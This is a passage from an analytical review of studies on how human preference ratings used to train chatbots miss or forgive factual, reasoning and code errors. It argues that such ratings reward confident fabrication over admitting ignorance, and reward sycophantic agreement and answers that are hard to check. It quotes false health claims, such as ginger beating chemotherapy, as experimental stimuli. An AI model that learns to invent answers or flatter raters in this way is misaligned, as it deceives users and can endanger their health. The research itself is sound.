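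Participants in this study estimated accuracy rather than choosing the answer they liked, so a taste for detail does not explain the result. The result is consistent with *Style Over Substance*, in which crowd raters also favoured long answers when judging accuracy.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State. The 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each sent the chatbot one question from a prepared set and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even when the information was blatantly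 wrong.

A patient who believed the claim about ginger could die, so these errors were far more dangerous than a wrong fact about a novel. The experiment can show that style made falsehoods more credible, but it can't show how much less credible they were than true answers, because every participant received false information. Participants may have doubted the ginger claim in both styles, but slightly less in the friendlier one.

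Liao and Sundar also gave some participants a way to check the chatbot's claims. One group saw only a small warning icon, a second had to click a button to verify the information before continuing, a third could click it if they wished, and a fourth had no such option. Trust fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of those who had the choice did so, and people who verified the information were less likely to accept false claims as accurate. This suggests that the friendly style worked partly by keeping people from noticing false information. However, people who chose to check may have been more sceptical from the start, so the voluntary clicks are weaker evidence than the compulsory ones.

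In a study at Aalborg University with only 24 participants, people rated confident answers as more credible and more often made the confident chatbot their main source of information. But some became suspicious when it seemed too sure of itself and couldn't support its answers, and one participant lost trust "immediately". In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less susceptible to its false statements. This doesn't contradict the other results, because politeness differs from assertiveness and fluency, but it is evidence against assuming that every pleasant feature of an answer distracts people from its errors.

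### Telling people what is false

In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) told participants which information was false so that they would not have to detect it themselves. The four experiments involved 300 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker chose five times between two prepared ChatGPT responses and earned 50 cents for about three minutes' work.

In the first experiment, 74 participants chose between two versions of the same response. One was plain text. In the other, true statements were bold and underlined, false ones were grey and crossed out, and opinions were unmarked. Participants chose the plain version 60 percent of the time. Both versions contained the same false statements, so participants were choosing whether to have them marked, although Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues describe the result as a preference for unmarked falsehoods. Participants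 commented that the marked version was handier for checking facts and the plain one looked neater. They could choose the plain version without losing information, because the marked version beside it had already shown them which statements were false.

The second experiment gave people a reason to want the markings. After each choice, the rejected version disappeared, and the participant had to say whether a particular sentence was true, false or not a factual claim. Anyone who answered wrongly had to wait 30 seconds before trying again. The preference for plain text nearly vanished. The 75 participants chose it 51 percent of the time.

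This second experiment also raises a doubt about the method, because marking a falsehood evidently does not guarantee that people take it in. People who had kept the marked version answered incorrectly 26 percent of the time, even though they could see the correct answer. If those who used the markings always answered correctly and the rest guessed among the three options, people used the markings in only about 61 percent of these cases.

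The other two experiments come closer to testing how people weigh a known error. They used questions about events too recent for ChatGPT to have known about. One response stated that ChatGPT might not know the answer, and the other confidently gave false information. Participants knew from the instructions that they would see one of each. In the third experiment, 71 people chose the false response 247 of 355 times, or 70 percent. The fourth added a true-or-false question after each choice, with the same 30-second penalty, and 80 people chose the false response 273 of 400 times, or 68 percent.

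Careless reading does not seem to explain the whole result. In the fourth experiment, people answered the follow-up question correctly 85 percent of the time after choosing the false response and 92 percent of the time after choosing the honest one. Guessing would have given 50 percent. If people always answered correctly when they understood the response and guessed when they didn't, they understood about 70 percent of the false responses they chose and 84 percent of the honest ones. About 64 percent of the choices they made with this understanding were still for the false response. This estimate is rough, partly because the penalty gave people a reason to read more carefully as they went along.

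The statistical tests treat five choices by one person as if five people had made them, so they overstate the effective sample size. In the worst case, each participant would choose the same way every time, and the effective sample size would be the number of participants. The preference for false information over an admission of ignorance would still be statistically significant in both experiments, but the preference for unmarked text in the first experiment would not.

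The published tables also contain mistakes. A breakdown by gender for the third experiment reverses the labels, so most people appear to have chosen the honest response, but the text and another table show the opposite. For the fourth experiment, the breakdowns by gender and education do not add up to the totals in the text. Still, the education table suggests that the preference for the false response was far from universal. People with a bachelor's degree chose it about 76 percent of the time and those with postgraduate education only 16 percent, though the postgraduate group probably had just nine people.

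Participants' choices were very different from what they said they wanted. In the fourth experiment, they gave an average rating of 4.8 on a five-point scale to the statement that ChatGPT should provide only accurate information, and 1.25 to the statement that it should provide information even if it is incorrect. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare this to people who praise healthy food and then eat junk food. But the participants had not asked the questions and did not need the answers, so a false response could not hurt them. Some may also have taken "prefer" to mean which response was better written or looked more like an answer. Someone who wanted to know what had really happened might choose differently.

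The honest response was also unattractive because it offered no information, so people who rejected it have not shown that they would choose a known falsehood over a known truth. Still, raters do have to judge such responses in practice, because a model sometimes lacks the answer. If the false response wins 70 percent of the time, a reward model fitted to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula would score it about 0.8 points above the honest one. Training on such scores would teach a model to invent an answer when it has none.

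Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues repeated the experiments with ChatGPT playing participants of the same gender, age and education. ChatGPT chose the honest response 71 percent of the time in the third experiment and 87 percent in the fourth, compared with 30 and 32 percent for the human participants.

People's choices between a false response and an admission of ignorance are the clearest evidence here that they discount errors they know about, though only when the truthful alternative gives them no information. The crowd raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiment were explicitly asked to report every error they found, so their error marks show that they missed some. The overconfidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured is also a failure to recognise wrong answers. The *Lord of the Rings* ratings could reflect missed errors, discounted errors or both. In the health experiment, people who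 checked the claims had lower trust, which points towards missed errors.

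## How much errors count in overall ratings

In ordinary preference data, unlike in these experiments, errors arise by accident, two answers to the same prompt differ in many ways at once, and the record contains only a score or a choice. To estimate how much errors count, researchers use regression, a statistical method that attributes part of the differences in scores to each feature of the answers.

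### What a regression can recover

Suppose raters have scored several hundred answers, and someone has noted which answers contain a factual error, which refuse the request and so on. The regression finds the numbers $c_1, c_2, \dots$ that reproduce the scores most closely:

$$\text{score} = b - c_1x_1 - c_2x_2 - \dots + \text{noise}$$

Here $x_1$ is 1 if an answer contains a factual error and 0 if it doesn't, $x_2$ is defined the same way for refusals, and $b$ is the expected score of an answer without errors. If answers with factual errors average 3.4 out of 5 and otherwise similar answers without them average 3.7, the coefficient $c_1$ is 0.3. For pairwise comparisons, researchers put the same kind of sum into the Bradley-Terry formula, and each coefficient measures how much a difference between two answers changes the odds that raters prefer one to the other.

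A coefficient is not the same as the weight raters give to a noticed error, because it also averages over the raters who missed it. If a share $d$ of raters notice an error and take off $w$ points, the coefficient is

$$c = d \times w$$

Neither a regression nor an average rating can separate how often raters notice errors from how much weight they give the errors they notice. A low regression coefficient may come from raters who care a great deal about the truth but seldom notice errors.

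The coefficient also depends on how accurately the errors were recorded. If the person recording them overlooks errors or marks true statements as false, the two groups of answers become more alike and the coefficient shrinks. Features left out of the regression can also distort it. If faulty answers tend to be more detailed and the regression doesn't control for detail, the points they gain for detail will offset some of the points they lose for errors.

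### Refusals and factual errors

Hosking and colleagues collected ratings of 900 answers from four models and from human writers. One group of crowd raters scored overall quality from 1 to 5. A separate group marked ten kinds of error, including factual errors, inconsistencies with the request, refusals of reasonable requests, repetition, bad grammar and harmful content. The researchers then predicted the quality scores from the errors using Lasso regression, which shrinks every coefficient towards zero and drops the features that predict little. Six of the ten kinds of error remained. Refusals lowered scores the most, and factual errors and inconsistencies much less.

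Refusals are also much easier to recognise. When several people marked the same answers, their agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Unreliable marks could explain much of the difference in coefficients. If the crowd's marks fell as far short of the researchers' as in the later experiment, the coefficient would capture at most 83 percent of the average loss that factual errors cause, and only 31 percent if half of the crowd's marks were false alarms.

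The Lasso also shrinks coefficients more for rare errors. In its standard form, with the setting used here and errors that occur independently, it reduces a coefficient by at least $0.01/(p(1-p))$ points, where $p$ is the share of answers marked with that error. This comes to about 0.2 points for factual errors, which the crowd marked in 6 percent of answers, and 0.5 points for refusals, marked in 1.9 percent. Refusals came first despite the larger reduction, so their lead over factual errors is probably real. But the crowd marked harmful content in only 0.3 percent of answers, which makes the reduction about 3.6 points on a scale that spans only four. Harmful content was therefore almost certain to drop out of the regression, and the fact that it did is not evidence that raters tolerate it.

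The raters who marked errors then gave each answer an overall score. For almost every kind of error, their scores followed the error marks more closely than did the scores of raters who had judged only overall quality. Hosking and colleagues conclude that looking for errors first primes people to count them. If so, factual errors count for little in overall ratings partly because raters usually aren't asked to look for them.

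The comparison may exaggerate this effect, however, because the error marks and the scores came from the same people in one case and from different people in the other. Someone who wrongly believes that a statement is false will both mark it and lower the score, so the marks and scores would be correlated even without priming. The average score also fell only slightly, from 3.65 without the error check to 3.59 with it. A better test would compare both sets of scores with error marks from a third group.

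### Severity in real conversations

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied regression to the severity of errors. It used about 5,200 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two models and pick the better reply. These users were judging answers to their own questions, unlike the hired raters in most experiments. The sample excluded ties and longer conversations and covered many kinds of request, such as advice, code and creative writing.

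GPT-4-Turbo then rated each answer on properties such as politeness and listed its errors, including false statements, contradictions of the user's request, and mistakes in mathematics or code. It labeled an error severe if it made the answer "totally wrong", moderate if it affected the answer's overall correctness, and minor if it affected correctness slightly or not at all. The regression used 29 properties, and for each one it used only which of the two answers did better. The table gives the estimated chance that an answer wins if it is better in one property and equal in all others, averaged over the kinds of request.

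| The answer has fewer | Chance that users prefer it | Chance that GPT-4-Turbo prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| Moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |

Users distinguished severe errors from minor ones, unlike the crowd in *Style Over Substance*, but their preference against severe errors was modest. Having more severe errors lowered an answer's score on the Bradley-Terry scale by about 0.53 points with users and 1.16 with GPT-4-Turbo. Users were indifferent to minor errors. This may be partly because minor errors were rare, at 0.23 per answer compared with about 0.6 for each of the other levels, and the method pulls estimates towards 50 percent when data are scarce. Rarity can't explain the difference between moderate and severe errors, which were about equally common.

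Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than GPT-4-Turbo. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because GPT-4-Turbo compiled the list of errors itself and so could recognise everything on it, while users may have missed much of it. Some entries were also doubtful. Team members checked a sample of 188 errors and agreed with 160, so users may have been right to ignore some of the rest.

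Severity in this study means how far an answer is from being correct, not how much harm it would do. A page of fever advice that gave ten times the correct dose but was otherwise sound might count as having only a moderate error. Totally wrong answers are also usually easier to spot, so users may have noticed more of the severe errors.

The results for separate kinds of request are less reassuring. Freedom from severe errors was among users' three most preferred properties in eight of eleven groups of requests, but not in advice, code or functional writing, which includes emails and legal documents. For advice, users' top three properties were rich information, length and good formatting, and "rich information" meant only that an answer seemed informative at first glance, whether or not it was accurate. Most groups contained only about 400 pairs, so the exact order of the 29 properties is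 uncertain. The result for advice still matters because these requests include questions where an error could do harm, such as a parent's question about a dose.

Users also disliked answers that admitted a limitation, such as the chatbot having no internet access. This was among the three least preferred properties in nine of the eleven groups, which fits the experiments in which people chose a confident falsehood over an admission of ignorance. When users had expressed an opinion in their question, they most preferred answers that supported it. When the question contained a mistake or a bias, GPT-4-Turbo most preferred answers that corrected it, but correction was not among the users' top three properties.

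In analyses of other preference data, accuracy has somewhat more effect on ratings. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected for training. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, but they also preferred truthful answers more often, other things being equal. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

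*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how well users' choices on Chatbot Arena matched various traits. Factual correctness came third (0.11), behind structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16). Admitting limits or uncertainty scored −0.05. The score multiplies agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the answers differ on the trait, so accuracy could score low simply because two answers are often equally accurate. As in the other two analyses, a language model judged which answer was more truthful.

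### What people say and what they reward

People say they care a lot about accuracy, which makes the low coefficients more surprising. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries rated the importance of various qualities in an AI's answers and then talked to several models. The 1,396 participants in the analysis gave "factual and informative" answers a mean importance of 88.7 out of 100, just below helpfulness at 89.6. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, so the researchers could compare different answers to the same person's prompt.

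Length had the strongest association with these ratings. Answers that were one standard deviation longer, a typical difference between answers to the same prompt, scored 5.6 points higher. The same increase in lists and headings was associated with ratings 1.9 points higher, while the same increase in refusals or disclaimers was associated with ratings 2.1 points lower. The survey had not asked about any of these features.

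Chen and colleagues also devised a text measure for each of seven qualities that the survey asked about. The model's identity and the answer's position on the screen explained 19.5 percent of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding the seven text measures raised this to 22.6 percent. Adding instead five features that the survey didn't ask about, including length, formatting and refusal language, raised it to 23.1 percent. Adding both sets raised it to 25.6 percent.

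The text measures cannot check whether anything is true, so they cannot establish that people claim to value facts but reward length. The measure for factual and informative answers counts numbers and capitalised words per 100 words. Recommending 150 milligrams per kilogram scores the same as recommending 15, and an invented expert called John Zen raises the score. This measure had almost no relation to how factual participants thought an answer was. Length was more strongly related, with participants perceiving longer answers as more factual and informative.

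Participants may therefore have rewarded length partly because it looked to them like knowledge. In support of this, those who gave a quality relatively high priority also gave relatively high ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality. This pattern is an average over the seven qualities, so it doesn't isolate factuality, but it suggests that people try to reward what they say they value, though their success depends on how well they can recognise it.

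People do react strongly to obvious failures. In *PRISM-X* (2026), which brought back 530 of the PRISM participants, ratings fell sharply when a model failed in its first reply and left the person with no real answer. Failures in the second turn lowered ratings less, and later ones had almost no effect. These failures were breakdowns rather than false statements, so the results don't show how people treat factual errors.

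### Experts who mark the errors themselves

If missed errors are the main problem, judges who know the subject and have to look for errors should give more informative ratings. *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (Sachdeva, Song and colleagues, 2024) collected such ratings in a dataset called HaluQuestQA. The dataset has 698 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each with the most popular human answer and one from GPT-4. In each of seven fields, including physics, law and history, three people who had or were studying for a relevant degree marked errors and chose the better answer. Together, the judges marked about 1,800 passages for factual errors, irrelevance, missing information, unhelpful references or examples, or a misconception in the question.

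The experts preferred GPT-4's answer 81 percent of the time, ranging from 67 percent in physics to 91 percent in history. Both kinds of answer scored well on factual accuracy and poorly on completeness and references. GPT-4 invented web links, which count as a problem with references under the scheme. Experts also mentioned clarity, conciseness and ease of understanding when explaining their choices.

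Experts with these preferences could still care about facts. GPT-4's answers had better error scores overall, so the more accurate answer was usually also the one with the better style. When both answers are largely accurate, even a judge who would reject any serious falsehood has to choose on other grounds, and a regression on such choices could give factual errors a low coefficient.

The dataset cannot show how experts weigh severity either, because its accuracy score is the share of sentences without a factual error. A sentence that gives a wrong year lowers the score as much as one that recommends a lethal dose. Agreement among the experts averaged only 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In physics it was 0.01, although this figure comes from only about 14 questions.

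### Preference or artefact

Low coefficients may reflect a sensible preference, because a small error can matter less than how useful the answer is. A parent has good reason to prefer a clear answer that gives the right dose but the wrong year to a confusing answer with no mistakes. Chatbot users often take this view. In *Who's Sorry Now*, about 18 percent of reactions to a factual error and 40 percent of reactions to a biased answer described the problem as minor. The Chatbot Arena users who were indifferent to minor errors but disliked severe ones fit this explanation well.

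But the explanation justifies a low weight only for errors that do little damage. Few parents would knowingly choose a better-formatted answer if it told them to give their child ten times the right dose. When a dangerous error barely lowers an answer's rating, it is more likely that raters didn't see the error or didn't understand what it meant.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that a rating may not express any preference at all. Decades of survey research show that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, partly to be cooperative. They also form opinions on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and they sometimes misread the task. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that rating data mix these responses with genuine preferences, and that developers should distinguish them before training on the data.

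The researchers mainly tested whether people give the same rating twice. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20 percent of these cases, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 large differences between ratings of identical exchanges and attributed 25 of them to the rater having no real opinion.

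In a second dataset, PluriHarms, a hundred people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 17 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to an equivalent request in more technical language. A rater who doesn't understand "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms" may also miss how serious a wrong dose in milligrams per kilogram is.

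In the same data, though, only 8 percent of paired ratings scored the less harmful request more than 15 points higher when one request was clearly more harmful than the other. Most people can rank harms when asked to, but raters giving an overall score are not asked to.

The opposing case is that inconsistent ratings can still be useful. Someone who prefers one answer in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference, which a model can reasonably learn from. Random mistakes should average out over many raters, and developers can use statistical models that account for differences in raters' reliability. Much of the inconsistency might also come from inattentive raters, whom developers could screen out. Nobody knows how common these problems are in the data that companies use, or how much they affect the finished models.

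Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a 75 percent preference can be worth training on, and that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But they found inconsistency even among people who had passed attention checks, and they argue that it is not random. In PluriHarms, the more inconsistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. Carelessness may be a simpler explanation for the lower ratings. If most of the requests were plainly harmful, careless answers spread across the scale would lower the average without any bias towards leniency.

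Averaging also doesn't fully correct for rater noise, even if the noise is purely random. Suppose attentive raters prefer a correct answer to one with a severe error 95 percent of the time, and to one with a minor error 60 percent of the time. If half of all raters choose at random, these figures fall to 72.5 and 55 percent. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the severe error still counts more than the minor one, but its gap shrinks by about two thirds, from 2.9 to 1.0, while the gap for the minor error shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2. More raters would make these estimates more precise without restoring the original gaps. A model of rater reliability could correct for this if each person judged enough answers, but it couldn't account for an error that every rater missed.

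None of the tests by Ghafouri and colleagues involved factual errors, so they provide only indirect evidence about accuracy. A stronger reason to suspect an artefact is that people say they value facts, perceive longer answers as more factual and may give errors more weight after looking for them. Such raters want accuracy but misjudge it. However, many participants who chose false information over an admission of ignorance understood what they were choosing, which is evidence against an artefact. A direct test would be to point out the errors in answers that raters have already scored and see whether the scores fall.

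## Errors in reasoning and code

A faulty step in an argument or a program is harder to check than a date, because the rater has to redo at least part of the work rather than look up the answer. The rater must then decide whether the step matters, since a single wrong step may or may not invalidate the conclusion.

Suppose a health service runs 20 clinics with 500 patients each and asks a chatbot whether to give every patient a pill. Over a year, the pill lowers the risk of a stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 and raises the risk of a serious bleed from 10 in 1,000 to 13 in 1,000. The service considers the two events equally bad. The table gives the main steps of three equally fluent answers.

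| Answer | Reasoning | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 × 500 = 10,000 patients. The pill prevents 10 strokes and causes 30 bleeds, or three bleeds for every stroke. | Don't use it |
| Arithmetic slip | 20 × 500 = 1,000 patients. The pill prevents 1 stroke and causes 3 bleeds, or three bleeds for every stroke. | Don't use it |
| Invalid inference | There are 10,000 patients. The pill cuts strokes by 50 percent and raises bleeds by only 30 percent, so it does more good than harm. | Use it |

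The slip makes both totals ten times too small, so the advice is still right. The invalid inference reverses the advice even though every figure in that answer is correct, and a service that followed it would have 20 more serious events a year. A rater who checked only the figures would mark down the answer with the slip and pass the one with the dangerous advice. A search would not expose the invalid inference, because the error is in comparing percentages of two different starting risks.

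### Programmers and wrong answers

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, tested how well programmers can do this kind of checking. They first examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and found incorrect information in 52 percent. The answers came from GPT-3.5, so that figure is out of date. In 54 percent of the incorrect answers, the model had misunderstood the question, and 36 percent contained factual errors such as invented links. The most common code errors were faulty logic (48 percent) and misuse of existing software functions (39 percent). Only 2 percent were syntax errors, which a computer reports at once, whereas code with faulty logic may run normally and give the wrong result.

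Twelve programmers, most of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They could run code and read documentation, but they got through an average of about five questions in 20 minutes, which left about two minutes per answer. They failed to recognise incorrect answers 39 percent of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35 percent of the time, and 77 percent of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

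ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so if errors had made no difference to people's choices, about 63 percent of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong. The actual share was higher, which could be chance, because participants preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times and did not all reach every question. Still, there is no sign that they avoided ChatGPT's answer when it was wrong. They did want correct answers and recognised some of the errors. They gave the human answers a much higher average score for correctness (4.41 out of 5, against 3.21 for ChatGPT's), and ten of the twelve named correctness as a main reason for their preferences.

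Kabir and colleagues observed that participants often missed errors that were slow to verify, because checking meant running the code or reading long documentation, and underestimated how wrong those answers were. They do not give separate miss rates for each type of error. Seven participants said that ChatGPT's clear and thorough explanations had persuaded them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, though the researchers found no significant link between missed errors and familiarity with the topic. With only twelve participants, the study could easily have missed such a link.

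### Paid reviewers and planted bugs

Reviewers with much more time still miss many errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run code and consult manuals, and took about 50 minutes to review each answer. Other contractors had planted subtle bugs in the code. The reviewers caught substantially fewer of these bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques. McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the reviewers writing fewer comments, followed by gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with some software libraries, and the difficulty of some bugs.

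The study also used natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and an ordinary rater had already caught. These were easier to find than the planted bugs and less severe on average. The most serious errors were therefore among the hardest to notice, whereas in experiments that make major errors absurd, those errors are easier to notice. The difference arose partly because the contractors deliberately made the planted bugs subtle, and partly because the natural set leaves out every bug that the original raters missed.

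Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more comprehensive critiques of natural bugs than reviewers working alone. Contractors who compared the two without knowing their source preferred the assisted critiques 60 percent of the time. But CriticGPT invented problems and raised trivial ones much more often than unassisted reviewers did. Assisted reviewers often deleted its comments, but their rate still fell between the two. Reviewers need time to rule out an invented problem, and a reviewer who believes it will mark down a correct answer. Settings that made CriticGPT catch more real bugs also made it invent more, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

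The CriticGPT study also came close to directly testing what happens when errors are pointed out in answers that raters have already scored. CriticGPT reviewed a large set of ChatGPT training answers, most of them not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor reread the answer alongside the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6 percent of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because CriticGPT had picked out the answers that looked faulty, and some contractors may have deferred to it. Still, contractors lowered ratings substantially once they knew about a problem, so at least some of the original high marks came from missed errors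 and not from indifference.

Critiques were less useful on hard problems. In another test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition problem was correct, without running the code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and an early critic model did not significantly improve it. OpenAI has since said on its alignment blog that CriticGPT was not suitable for practical use. The company's later code reviewer, based on GPT-5.1-Codex, can run code and read a whole project, and finds more real bugs than GPT-5 with fewer false alarms.

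Help from a model may also direct people to less severe errors. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 developers reviewed programs with planted faults. Those who started from a review by ChatGPT found more low-severity faults than those who worked alone, but no more high-severity ones.

### Following an argument step by step

Readers often miss errors even in simple reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 American university students worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Each student judged ten solutions, nine of which contained an error. Those who read ordinary step-by-step text judged 73.5 percent of the solutions correctly, taking about 65 seconds on each. A student who rejected every solution without reading it would have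 scored 90 percent. The students must have accepted between 18 and 29 percent of the flawed solutions, depending on how they judged the sound one. They identified the exact faulty step 66 percent of the time. When the researchers presented the same reasoning as an interactive diagram, students identified the faulty step 85 percent of the time and took no longer.

People do not necessarily prefer the format that best helps them find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 participants GPT-5's reasoning in six text formats, with one planted error in some of the examples. With plain step-by-step text, participants located 95 percent of the errors and reported errors in 8 percent of sound examples. With the most popular format, which set out a plan before the solution, they located 57 percent of the errors and reported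 errors in 19 percent of sound examples. Each percentage is based on only about two dozen judgements, but if the pattern holds, training on preferences could favour answers that are harder to check.

Some errors are also much easier to see than others. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 crowd workers each read a model's reasoning about one moral situation. They said whether it contained an error and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

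| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Important step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

A missing step lowered trust in the system the least, mainly because fewer people noticed it. Compared with sound reasoning, a missing step led an additional 24 percent of people to report an error and lowered trust by 0.37 points. Contradictions led an additional 54 percent to report an error and lowered trust by 0.90 points, so the loss of trust per additional person reporting an error was nearly the same. Compared with a neutral tone, a confident tone reduced the odds that people reported an error by about 39 percent but did not change their trust.

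Readers can spot a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but to notice a missing step they have to know what the argument needs. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), expert referees read AI-written proofs for ten unpublished research problems in mathematics. They repeatedly found that the proofs covered routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to papers that did not contain the result.

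### Time and expertise on the job

Commercial raters often have less time than the reviewers in McAleese and colleagues' study. In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, the sociologist Casilli quotes a Guardian report on people who rate Google's AI products for the contractor GlobalLogic. One rater said her time limit had shrunk from 30 minutes per task to 15, and that she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more, in that time.

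Some raters also have to judge subjects they do not know. GlobalLogic used to tell raters working on Google's chatbot Gemini to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. According to Android Authority, which cites TechCrunch, new instructions told them not to skip prompts that require specialised knowledge. A rater with no training in statistics could then receive the question about the pill and have little except the answer's fluency to judge it by.

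Thorough checking is expensive. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that GlobalLogic's American raters earn $16 to $21 an hour. At that rate, a 15-minute task costs $4 to $5 in labour, and a 50-minute review like those in the OpenAI study would cost $13 to $18. Developers who need a great many ratings have a strong reason to choose the shorter task, even though raters will miss more errors.

These reports describe one contractor and rely partly on individual workers' accounts, so they cannot show how the whole industry works. Google also disputes their relevance to training, and a spokesperson told the Guardian that the ratings help the company measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

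### When the expert is wrong

Hiring experts and giving them more time would remove many of these limits, but experts don't fully agree about errors in reasoning either. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of AI systems on research-level mathematics, pairs of graders agreed 94 percent of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 67 percent of the time on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. Two graders guessing at random on that yes-or-no question would agree half the time.

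Such disagreements can arise because one grader misses an error or because graders weigh the same error differently. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared grades that teaching assistants and a language model gave to students' proofs. When two assistants disagreed, one of them had often missed an error. When the model disagreed with the assistants, it had often identified a real mistake but penalized it more harshly, partly because the line between a "major" and a "minor" error is subjective. The referees for Abouzaid and colleagues used four grades, from essentially flawless to reject, based largely on how much work it would take to repair a proof, and some referees had to ask where the boundaries between grades lay.

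A more basic problem arises when the model is right and the expert is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each with a solution by a specialist. A world expert would typically need up to about a day to solve one without AI. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of them. The graders had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the human solutions. Each corrected solution matched the model's answer.

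The better the model, the more damage such mistakes do to the standard. Suppose the experts' solutions are wrong in a share $k$ of problems and the model's answers in a share $m$, independently of each other, and that two wrong answers never match. Among the answers that graders mark wrong, the share that is actually right is

$$\frac{k(1-m)}{k+m-km}$$

If the experts are wrong on 6 percent of problems and the model is wrong on 50 percent, about 6 percent of the answers the experts mark wrong are right. If the model is wrong on only 2 percent, about 75 percent of the answers they mark wrong are right, even though the experts are as accurate as before. A developer who trained the model on their marks would then often penalize correct answers.

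Six percent may be too low an estimate for difficult material. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote to test AI. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) notes that Epoch AI, which publishes FrontierMath, reviewed all 350 problems in 2026 and found errors in 42 percent. Epoch AI revised 135 problems and removed 12.

Expert judgement is still useful in some cases. Experts can recognise that ten cups of coffee a day is bad advice for stress, and the physics specialists recognised their own mistakes once someone had a reason to look again. But where models perform as well as specialists, a disagreement shows only that at least one of them has made an error, and finding out which may require redoing the calculation.

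The errors that remain in strong models are also hard to spot. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) found that weaker models mostly applied the wrong physics. Stronger ones usually applied the right physics but miscalculated, answered a slightly different question, or gave a familiar textbook result instead of the one the problem required. Researchers dispute whether training on human ratings makes wrong answers more convincing, but a textbook result will look right to any grader who remembers it. If the expert has made the same substitution, their answer will match the model's, and there will be no disagreement to prompt a check.

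## What the ratings reward: a model of the accuracy incentive

Raters miss many errors in facts, reasoning and code, and they forgive some of those they notice. A simple model shows how much each tendency changes the accuracy incentive, which is the extra reward a language model gets for making an answer more correct.

Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one that reads better. The wrong answer's style is worth $b$ points on the Bradley-Terry scale. A share $d$ of raters notice the error and subtract $w$ points, and the rest judge by style alone. With the Bradley-Terry formula written as $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is an answer's lead, the wrong answer wins with probability

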